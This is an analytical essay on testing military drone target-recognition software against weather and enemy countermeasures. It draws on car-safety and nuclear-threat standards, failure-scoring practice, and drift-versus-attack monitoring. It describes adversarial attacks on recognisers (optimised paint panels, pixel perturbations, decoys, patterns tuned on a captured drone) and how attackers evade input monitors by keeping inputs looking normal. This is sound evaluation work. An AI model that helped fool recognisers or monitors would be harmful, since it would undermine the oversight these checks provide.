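| Chance fog | Random-sample | 33 misses in 1,000 random passes | The region's normal traffic and weather | One year | Operational testers |
| Chosen fog | Countermeasure | 24 misses in 200 passes over many foggy days | Visibility of at least 500 metres | One year | Operational testers |
| Standard netting | Countermeasure | 200 passes for each net, with at most 26 misses | Three listed nets, in a single layer | Six months | Operational testers |
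| Optimised paint | Worst-case for panels; full-body paint excluded | Computer search, then passes over printed panels | Panels of up to one square metre | Six months, or a leak of the software | Live-fire team |
| Decoys | Countermeasure, for false alarms | 200 passes over each captured model | Listed models only | Three months | Operational testers |
| New vehicle | Excluded | Tests with known types left out of training | Listed types; the operator checks anything flagged as unfamiliar | First confirmed sighting | Programme manager |
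| New tactic | Excluded | Free-play exercises and a log of successful tricks | Listed tactics; nothing enforces this | First confirmed sighting | Commander using the drone |

A new version of the software ends every entry early. Each row has only one owner, the person or team that has to act when an entry ends. This keeps the operational testers and the live-fire team from each assuming that the other will handle the same truck. Somebody other than the owner should accept the remaining risk, because a test team shouldn't decide whether its own results are good enough.

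The commander now has two figures to plan with. The drone misses under 5% of trucks if the enemy ignores it, and under 20% if every crew uses the most effective trick covered by a countermeasure claim. The second figure covers only one trick at a time. A netted truck in fog is a separate case, which the testers have to add to the list or exclude.

### What road-vehicle standards do with attacks

Carmakers also have to separate ordinary variation from deliberate attack, and they use a different standard for each. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a camera can't make out a pedestrian in heavy rain. ISO/SAE 21434 (SAE, 2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's first concept to its decommissioning. ISO assigns the effects of weather to the first standard and attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities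 to the second.

Some deliberate behaviour still falls under ISO 21448. The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver who stops paying attention because the car seems to be steering itself. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The final draft's example of feature abuse, given by GlobalSpec, is a substitute hand that fools the sensor checking whether a driver is holding the wheel. A cybersecurity team might not take on this decoy either, since the driver hasn't broken into anything. Striped trucks could also be left uncovered by both the safety standard and the cybersecurity team.

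The two kinds of analysis also measure different things. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies both to self-driving cars. The safety analysis rates how severe a hazard is, how often the car is exposed to it, and whether the driver can still control the car. The security analysis rates an attack's impact and feasibility. An object that the software has never seen appears in the safety analysis as something the car meets by chance, and in the security analysis as something an attacker puts in its path.

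Exposure plays the same role as the condition share, while feasibility depends on what the attack costs. A safety analyst in April 2026 would have given striped trucks almost no exposure and probably dropped them. A security analyst would have noted that paint is cheap and easy to apply. Pavlitska and colleagues propose doing both analyses in one joint process, because neither covers every failure alone. In their example, they rate implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, as more important for security than for safety. Those ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than incident data, but the proposal to look at each weakness twice doesn't depend on them.

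Safety methods can also help with attacks. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the improvement cycle from the earlier edition of ISO 21448 to work out which parts of a system fail when an attacker compromises a sensor. A drone's test team could likewise use its fog trials to study an enemy who waits for fog.

The main assumption behind ISO 21448 applies less well to weapons. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the standard's method as shrinking the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable, and notes that the standard assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before the vehicle goes on sale. That is demanding even for cars, but other drivers seldom invent new situations to make a car fail, so each year of driving should leave fewer surprises. An enemy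 keeps creating new scenarios for a weapon, and has more reason to do so as the weapon gets better at handling the known ones.

The standard's monitoring after release carries over more easily. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 relies on feedback from the field even after release, but criticises the standard as vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance target for each component. Truck-hunting drones have a similar problem, because "fewer than 20% missed" is a target for the recogniser, and somebody still has to work out whether it's good enough to stop a convoy.

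### What nuclear regulators do with enemies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) defines the attacker that American nuclear plants must defend against. The attacker's capabilities include attacking in several groups through several entrances, getting help from an insider, and bringing a vehicle bomb by land or water. The rule defines the threat by these capabilities, regardless of who the attackers are or who sponsors them.

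A countermeasure list could follow the same principle. Testers can work with a description such as "a crew with two standard nets per truck, ordinary paint and no copy of the software", whatever the crew's motives. The nuclear rule's general terms are also public, while details such as specific weapons are in restricted documents. The Commission can update those documents after its regular threat reviews, as long as the changes stay within the rule. A weapons programme could likewise publish the kinds of countermeasure it has tested without revealing which net works best.

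Deciding where the threat should stop has been much harder. The Commission set the limit at the largest attacker that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, argued in court that the threat should not depend on what private guards can manage. A countermeasure list could become circular in the same way if developers include only the nets that their software can handle. Somebody outside the programme, such as an intelligence office, should therefore control what goes on the list.

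Past attacks don't settle the size of the threat either. Some commenters wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Commission replied that one official report counted four separate hijackings, while another counted a single act by four teams. Weapons testers similarly have to decide whether 400 decoys around 100 vehicles are one large deception or many small ones.

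A defined threat also goes out of date, and revising it doesn't necessarily make it stricter. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed rules with more flexible criteria. The Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Commission expects the changes to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that plant owners could dismiss their armed responders and depend on local police. A weapons programme under pressure to save money might also use a review to shorten its list of threats. If a claim lapses on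 its expiry date, renewing it requires current evidence, and postponing the review doesn't extend the approval.

Nuclear plants aren't responsible for defending against some attackers. *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), a 1967 Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, exempts licence applicants from providing measures specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Commission adopted the rule amid concern that Cuba might attack plants in Florida, and has kept the exclusion in its new framework for advanced reactors, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*.

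The exclusion is reasonable for a power plant because the armed forces are responsible for stopping a foreign military attack. A weapon's designers can't leave enemy action to someone else, because weapons normally operate against an enemy. An argument that left out enemy action would cover only a drone that nobody was trying to avoid. An exclusion for a weapon therefore has to be narrow, and the commander needs another way to handle the excluded case, such as radar for dense fog.

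The Commission also declined to draw a fixed line between the plant's duties and the government's, and it expects guards to keep responding to an attacker stronger than the defined threat, though less effectively. Testers can usefully apply the same expectation to a drone by trying a few cases just beyond the list, such as two layers of netting instead of one. A drone that misses 13% of trucks under one layer and 95% under two is much riskier to field than one whose misses rise gradually from 13% to 25%, even though both pass the same countermeasure claim.

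### Two objections

A third claim adds paperwork. Fifteen countermeasures that each expire after three months would require 60 renewals a year, more than one a week. The trials also take time. At ten passes an hour, 1,000 passes require 100 hours of flying, which is a lot for a cheap drone whose developers change the software every month.

Much of this work is necessary anyway, because the Department of Defense's manual already requires tests of unfamiliar inputs and evasion. The results can be used as evidence for the countermeasure claim. If the software and the nets are unchanged, the owner can renew the claim without any flying, by checking recent field reports and signing again. When the software changes, testers can run the new version on video recorded during earlier passes, provided the developers haven't trained on that video. This fits the manual's call for as much test automation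 as possible. Replayed video won't reveal problems with a new camera, and a small programme may still have to test three countermeasures and exclude the rest, but the commander would at least be able to see those exclusions in writing.

A system can still pass when the evaluator considers enemy behaviour, despite the other objection, which is that every case then falls under the worst-case claim. Under the five questions, that claim covers only sets that a team can search. Most known tricks go on the countermeasure list, where the drone may sometimes fail but must stay below a stated failure rate. The objection would hold if the worst-case claim had to cover every action within the enemy's means, because the tarpaulin defeats any camera.

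When a recogniser fails a worst-case test, it is also useful to record what the successful attack cost and what it required. Suppose a $20 can of spray paint defeats one recogniser every time, while the cheapest attack anyone has found against another is a $2,000 printed wrap whose colours must match exactly. Both would fail a claim to withstand everything the enemy can afford. But if a truck crew can buy the paint in any hardware shop and has nowhere to print the wrap, the second recogniser is still much better to field.

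## What happens when neither claim covers a case

The five questions help only if a failure reaches somebody who has to answer them. A missed truck can be left out of the evidence before then, even when both test teams follow their own rules.

### How forty passes disappear

Suppose a drone makes 500 passes over trucks on a test range (all figures are invented). The soldiers playing the enemy have heard about the striped trucks in Ukraine, so they paint stripes on some of theirs, and 40 of the passes are over striped trucks. The drone misses the truck on 9 of the 460 passes over plain trucks and on 18 of the 40 passes over striped ones.

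The reliability testers then meet to score the results. One points out that the soldiers painted the stripes to fool the software. That makes the stripes enemy action, which the security team is responsible for testing. The testers exclude the 40 passes and report 9 misses in 460, or 2%.

The security team receives the 18 misses, but its test plan covers only patterns deliberately tuned to the recogniser, and nobody tuned these. The team classes them as ordinary drift, a gradual change in the inputs, and leaves them out too. In the team's own trials, the drone missed 10 of 200 trucks with optimised panels, so the team reports a miss rate of 5%.

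The programme's summary gives a miss rate of 2% in normal use and 5% under attack, and both figures are correct. Neither report includes the 45% miss rate on striped trucks.

The way the testers set the striped passes aside also matters:

| Treatment of the striped passes | Misses counted | Passes counted | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 27 | 500 | 5.4% |
| Remove the 40 passes | 9 | 460 | 2.0% |
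| Keep the passes but cancel the 18 misses | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |

In the last row, the striped trucks improve the drone's score because the score includes its successes on them but not its misses. A drone tested only on striped trucks would have a reported miss rate of zero.

### Which failures count

Military testers excluded some failures long before they tested AI. Under a 1978 US military standard, *Failure Classification for Reliability Testing*, they were to classify every failure as relevant or nonrelevant. Only relevant failures counted toward the failure rate or the decision to accept the equipment.

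*MIL-C-45978A (AR)*, an old equipment specification, breaks the choice into yes-or-no steps. In one step, testers check whether a malfunction came from abuse of the test item, an accident or "unrealistic operating conditions". If it did, they don't count it as a failure. *MIL-C-45975B(AR)*, a specification for a cannon, has a similar exclusion, and the U.S. Army's *MIL-S-62469(AT)* excludes failures from "system operation outside established requirements".

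These rules make sense for machinery, since a manufacturer shouldn't be responsible when a crew skips maintenance. None of these clauses mentions the enemy, but either exclusion could cover a truck with white stripes. Someone could call the stripes unrealistic, and whether they fall outside the requirements depends on the contract's wording. A requirement to "detect military trucks" includes them, while one to "detect military trucks in service colours" doesn't.

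More recent American practice leaves much of this to a meeting. *DOT&E Reliability Course* (Avery, Bell and colleagues, 2016) explains the process to staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office. Before the test, a document defines what counts as a failure. Afterwards, a scoring conference, which may include the programme manager, decides whether each incident was a failure, how severe it was, and who or what was responsible, such as the software or the operator. The conference can also class an incident as "No Test".

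Britain has a similar system. According to SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a committee chaired by a member of the Ministry of Defence's project team separates incidents that are relevant to the reliability estimate from those that aren't. It then sorts the relevant ones by cause, and one possible cause is "exceeding the design specification".

A failure count used in a contract has to settle who pays for the repair, but a commander needs to know how often the drone will miss a truck, whoever is to blame. Avery and colleagues take the commander's view. They tell the testing office to count all failures, including those caused by the crew, and warn against "situational scoring". In their example, a drone that crashes on its way home still counts as a failure, even though it had finished its work over the target. They add that the office must score failures independently and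 treat the agreed criteria only as guidance. The 18 misses count by that standard, and also under Directive 3000.09, which lists enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure.

A reader still has to check which measure a report uses. DOT&E's *Supplement to the Memorandum of Agreement on Multi-Service Operational Test and Evaluation* (2017) includes a glossary of Army terms, in which the "inherent" value reflects only the design and assumes an ideal operating environment. Another measure includes incidents caused by accidents, maintenance errors and abuse. The same vehicle can therefore have two legitimate but quite different reliability figures.

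Independent scoring also takes staff, and the testing office has lost most of its staff. Its authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which cites Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The same reorganisation, ordered in May 2025, ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Avery and colleagues wrote their course. GAO (2026) found that a halt to work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Officials with more programmes to oversee, some outside their expertise, will find it harder to challenge a programme's own scoring.

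An easy safeguard is to print the exclusions beside the miss rate, for example "9 misses in 460 passes; 40 further passes, with 18 misses, excluded as enemy action." Somebody should also add up the passes in all the reports and compare the total with the number flown. If any passes are missing from the reports, someone should be made responsible for them.

### What the commander sees

A commander who has only the two reported figures expects the drone to miss 2 trucks in 100. If 60% of the trucks on the road have stripes, the drone will miss about 28 in 100.

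The commander may also be too confident that a road is clear when the drone reports nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a truck is on the road before the drone looks, and the drone raises no false alarms. If the drone misses 2% of trucks and reports nothing, there is about a 2% chance that a truck is there. If it misses 45%, the chance is 31%.

The misses will also tend to cluster where they help the enemy. Suppose ten roads carry 100 trucks each, and the enemy has enough paint for 100 trucks. It paints the ones on the road that supplies its next attack. The drone misses 45 trucks there and 2 on each of the other roads, or 63 in 1,000. In a monthly report, the 6.3% average may look tolerable even though the drone missed nearly half the trucks supplying the attack.

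When the enemy attacks with more fuel than anyone expected, people will disagree about why it was missed. Fog, paint, a software fault and an inattentive operator could all explain it. A manufacturer has a reason to blame the enemy if its contract excludes failures the enemy caused, and a security team has a reason to blame drift. The unit can determine the cause only if it has kept the video from passes on which the software found nothing. A unit short of storage will probably delete those recordings first because they seem the least interesting.

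### Kosovo and the solar storm

People made both kinds of mistake about causes long before recognition software existed. During NATO's 78-day bombing campaign in the 1999 Kosovo war, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks and guns, and NATO's count of destroyed vehicles has been in dispute ever since.

That September, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, presented a review of the pilots' claims. Of 181 reported strikes on tanks, the review accepted 93 as hits, attributed 9 to decoys and 19 to repeated strikes on the same tank, and could not confirm the other 60. The Pentagon's *Kosovo/Operation Allied Force After-Action Report* (2000) also gave the figure of 93. But *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000), a Newsweek article, reported that an unreleased US Air Force survey had found only 14 destroyed tanks on the ground. NATO argued that Yugoslav troops had towed many damaged vehicles away before inspectors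 arrived.

NATO's figures support a more modest account of decoys in Kosovo than writers often give. Known decoys account for 5% of the reported tank strikes, and another 60 strikes, a third of the total, have no agreed explanation. Some of those 60 may also have hit decoys. So may some of the 93 accepted hits, in which case NATO counted decoys as real tanks.

The opposite mistake nearly happened on 23 May 1967, when radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain that watched for Soviet missiles all appeared to be jammed. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016) reconstruct the day in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*. American commanders regarded jamming of these radars as a possible act of war, and the Air Force began to ready more aircraft. Military solar forecasters then reported a huge solar flare. The sun was producing a burst of radio waves strong enough to interfere with the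 radars, all three sites were in daylight, and the "jamming" faded as the burst did. The account of the alert relies partly on retired officers' memories decades later, but observatories recorded the burst at the time.

The radar screens could not show whether the interference came from the Soviet Union or the sun. The commanders found out from people who were monitoring the sun separately. A drone programme can make similar independent checks using visibility readings from weather stations, road temperature, and traffic counts from a sensor that doesn't rely on the recogniser. If the drone starts missing trucks on a clear, mild day, weather is an unlikely explanation.

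### Whether monitoring can tell drift from attack

Monitoring software compares recent pictures with the training pictures and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Paint, frost or a dirty lens can trigger the alarm.

The cause hardly matters for an immediate decision. A drone that hands control to an operator when its pictures look unfamiliar should do so whether the enemy or the weather is the cause.

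The cause does matter when an evaluator forecasts next month's failure rate, even if the pictures are the same. Suppose 10% of trucks look unfamiliar, and the drone misses 45% of those and 2% of the rest. It currently misses 6.3% overall. If the cause is frost, the rate will fall when the weather warms up. If the cause is paint that crews chose because it works, the rate could climb towards 45% as more crews use it.

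*USAD* (2026) reports encouraging results for a detector tested on batches of small everyday photographs. The harmless shift was a newer collection of the same kinds of picture, and the attack changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255 to fool an image recogniser. With the alarm set to go off for 1% of the harmless batches, the detector's two measures caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the attacked ones. The stricter default setting, which assumes no shift, can go off for small harmless changes.

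This shows that software can separate one natural shift from one digital attack, but not that it can recognise an enemy's intention. An enemy may paint its trucks instead of adjusting individual pixels, or wait for fog, which looks the same whether or not anyone waited for it.

An enemy can also keep the inputs looking normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this problem in fraud detection, where criminals change how they commit fraud but preserve the statistical profile of legitimate payments. Monitors that check only the inputs miss the change, as they would miss a good decoy. The paper also argues that monitoring needs to detect even subtle shifts that make decisions worse, and that shifts that don't harm decisions shouldn't trigger any action. A drone programme therefore has to look for errors as well as unusual images.

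People can check for missed trucks directly, because the zebra stripes are obvious to a human. Someone can watch a random sample of the clips in which the software found nothing. If 3% of those clips contain a missed truck, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This works for paint that fools only software, but not for a truck under a good net, which a person could miss too.

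Before relying on a monitor, testers can measure how often it confuses drift with attack. They could borrow the design of *CAShift* (2025), a benchmark for software that detects attacks on cloud systems. It divides activity logs into groups, for instance by application, trains detectors on one group, and tests them on that group and on others where normal behaviour is different. A drone's testers could train a monitor on summer traffic, then test it on summer and winter traffic, each with and without painted trucks. The alarm rates in the four cases would show whether winter alone triggers alarms and whether it makes the monitor worse at detecting painted trucks.

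Detecting a shift quickly is also difficult. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that monitoring tools generally detect a shift more often when they examine larger batches of pictures, called windows. But larger windows take longer to fill and may take longer to process.

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of familiar trucks and 80% of unfamiliar ones (invented figures), and the share of unfamiliar trucks rises from zero to 10%. The monitor will then flag 12.5% of all trucks instead of 5%. If the testers allow a false alarm in at most 1% of windows, a window of 50 trucks has a 28% chance of revealing the change, and a window of 200 has a 92% chance. On a road where the drone sees 20 trucks a day, the larger window takes ten days to fill. The calculation assumes that the software detects the striped trucks, because the monitor can't flag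 an undetected truck.

Evidence about the cause may come after developers have retrained the software. If the unfamiliar trucks had frost on them, they will look the same after the update, and the drones will find them. If crews chose the paint because it worked, they have a reason to change it once the drones start finding striped trucks again. A new pattern soon after each update would be good evidence that an enemy is responding. But the lack of a new pattern wouldn't rule out a responding enemy, since crews may be slow to notice or may have run out of paint.

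### How long a result stays valid

The public record from Ukraine gives only a rough idea of how quickly crews adapted. Ukraine had been using Hornets since the spring of 2026, and photographs of striped trucks appeared in late May. By the time RFE/RL reported on the stripes a few days later, a picture of the swirling pattern was already circulating. That suggests months at most between the weapon's arrival and the paint, and perhaps days between patterns. But the photographs' dates show only when somebody posted them, so the trucks may have been painted earlier, and two units may have chosen different patterns at the same time.

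There is even less information about how quickly Ukraine updates its software. Maurin hypothesizes that a decoy's false signature may work on first exposure and then fail once developers have trained the software on confirmed examples.

Humphreys thought that developers would need thousands of pictures of the new paint to retrain the model. Suppose they need 3,000 and the drones record 200 usable ones a day (all figures here are invented). Collecting the pictures takes 15 days, retraining 2 and testing 5, so the delay is 22 days. If every crew changes its paint on the same day once a month, the drone misses 45% of trucks for 22 days and 2% for the other 8, an average of about 34%. If crews change their paint every 20 days, each retrained model is out of date before testing ends.

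Developers could shorten the wait by editing stripes into pictures they already have. If this cuts collection to 3 days without making the software worse, the average falls to about 16%. Testing then takes up five of the remaining ten days. A programme that skipped testing could lower the average to 9% if nothing else had gone wrong with the new version, but it would have no check for other faults.

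The programme can also calculate when a test result should expire. Let L be the highest acceptable miss rate, g the rate on ordinary trucks, f the rate on disguised ones, and v the fastest rate at which the disguise could spread, as a share of all trucks per week. Starting from no disguised trucks, the result stays within the limit for

(L − g) / (v × (f − g))

weeks. With a limit of 10%, miss rates of 2% and 45%, and a disguise that spreads to at most 5% more of the trucks each week, that is about 3.7 weeks. If reports from the field take a week to arrive, the programme should plan on less than three. For a disguise nobody has tested, the cautious choice is to assume that the drone misses every truck, which cuts the period to 11 days.

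These periods are too short for most programmes to repeat a full test each time. A more practical approach is to keep the expiry date, make small checks in between, and retest early if one of these signs appears:

| Sign | Natural explanation | Enemy explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field photographs show a new finish or attachment | A new supplier or a repair | A disguise | Copy it and fly 100 passes |
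| The unfamiliar-picture alarm goes off in two windows in a row | A change of season or a dirty lens | New paint or vehicles | A person looks at the flagged pictures that day |
| The software reports fewer trucks, but radar shows as much traffic as before | Haze or a camera fault | Camouflage that works | Watch clips in which the software found nothing |
| Misses bunch together on one road or at certain hours | Local weather or terrain | The enemy has found a weakness | Compare with weather records, then retest in those conditions |
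| The enemy captures an intact drone | None | It can now tune patterns to the software | Repeat the worst-case search |

The programme can make the first check before anyone has settled the cause, then use the result to decide which failure rate to update.

### When a published weakness becomes a chosen one

An enemy can also learn about a weakness by reading the test results. In 2026 the Pentagon gave this as a reason for taking its weapons-test reports off its public pages. On 30 July its weapons-testing office, DOT&E, removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI* reports that the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to people with a military or government access card.

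The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered, unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. This concern is plausible because software can easily compare hundreds of entries over many years and find the conditions in which a type of sensor keeps failing, even if a single report reveals little.

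Critics replied that the law requires publication. POGO cites one statute requiring the office to give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report, and another requiring the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. In the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, she and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that the Pentagon restore the reports. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times that Congress would have much less information for its decisions on weapons programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

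In the most recent of the reports, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E asks for significant, sustained investment so that testers can imitate new enemy systems. Congress needs to know about that shortage before it sets a budget, but an enemy might infer that testers haven't yet checked American weapons against its newest equipment.

Removing the old reports seems a weak way to keep them from an enemy. They had been public for years, anyone with the address could still open many of them on the Pentagon's site on 17 August, and POGO has published an archive. The restriction can mainly protect future reports, and the official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft didn't clarify whether those would be public. The public may also have lost less than it once would have. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told the magazine that the reports had already become much less informative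 than they were under earlier directors.

The drone example from the discussion of weather shows how publishing a test report can do harm. Suppose an enemy that hasn't read the report can double the share of any condition, while one that has read it can multiply the share by five by planning its movements around the results. The drone's overall miss rate would then rise from 5.6% to 11.5%, though neither the drone nor the weather has changed.

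Secrecy would prevent this only until the enemy found out for itself. Enemy truck crews can see fog and count their losses, so a report on fog mostly saves them time. But they might never discover a printed pattern that defeats the software. A sensible rule would be to publish results for conditions the enemy can easily observe and try out, and to restrict the details of attacks that could be found only with access to the software. Congress could still receive both.

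The assurance argument also has to change when a weakness becomes public. An evaluator who had treated fog as a natural condition should then assume that the enemy may wait for it. Taking down the report that disclosed the weakness doesn't restore the old failure rate.
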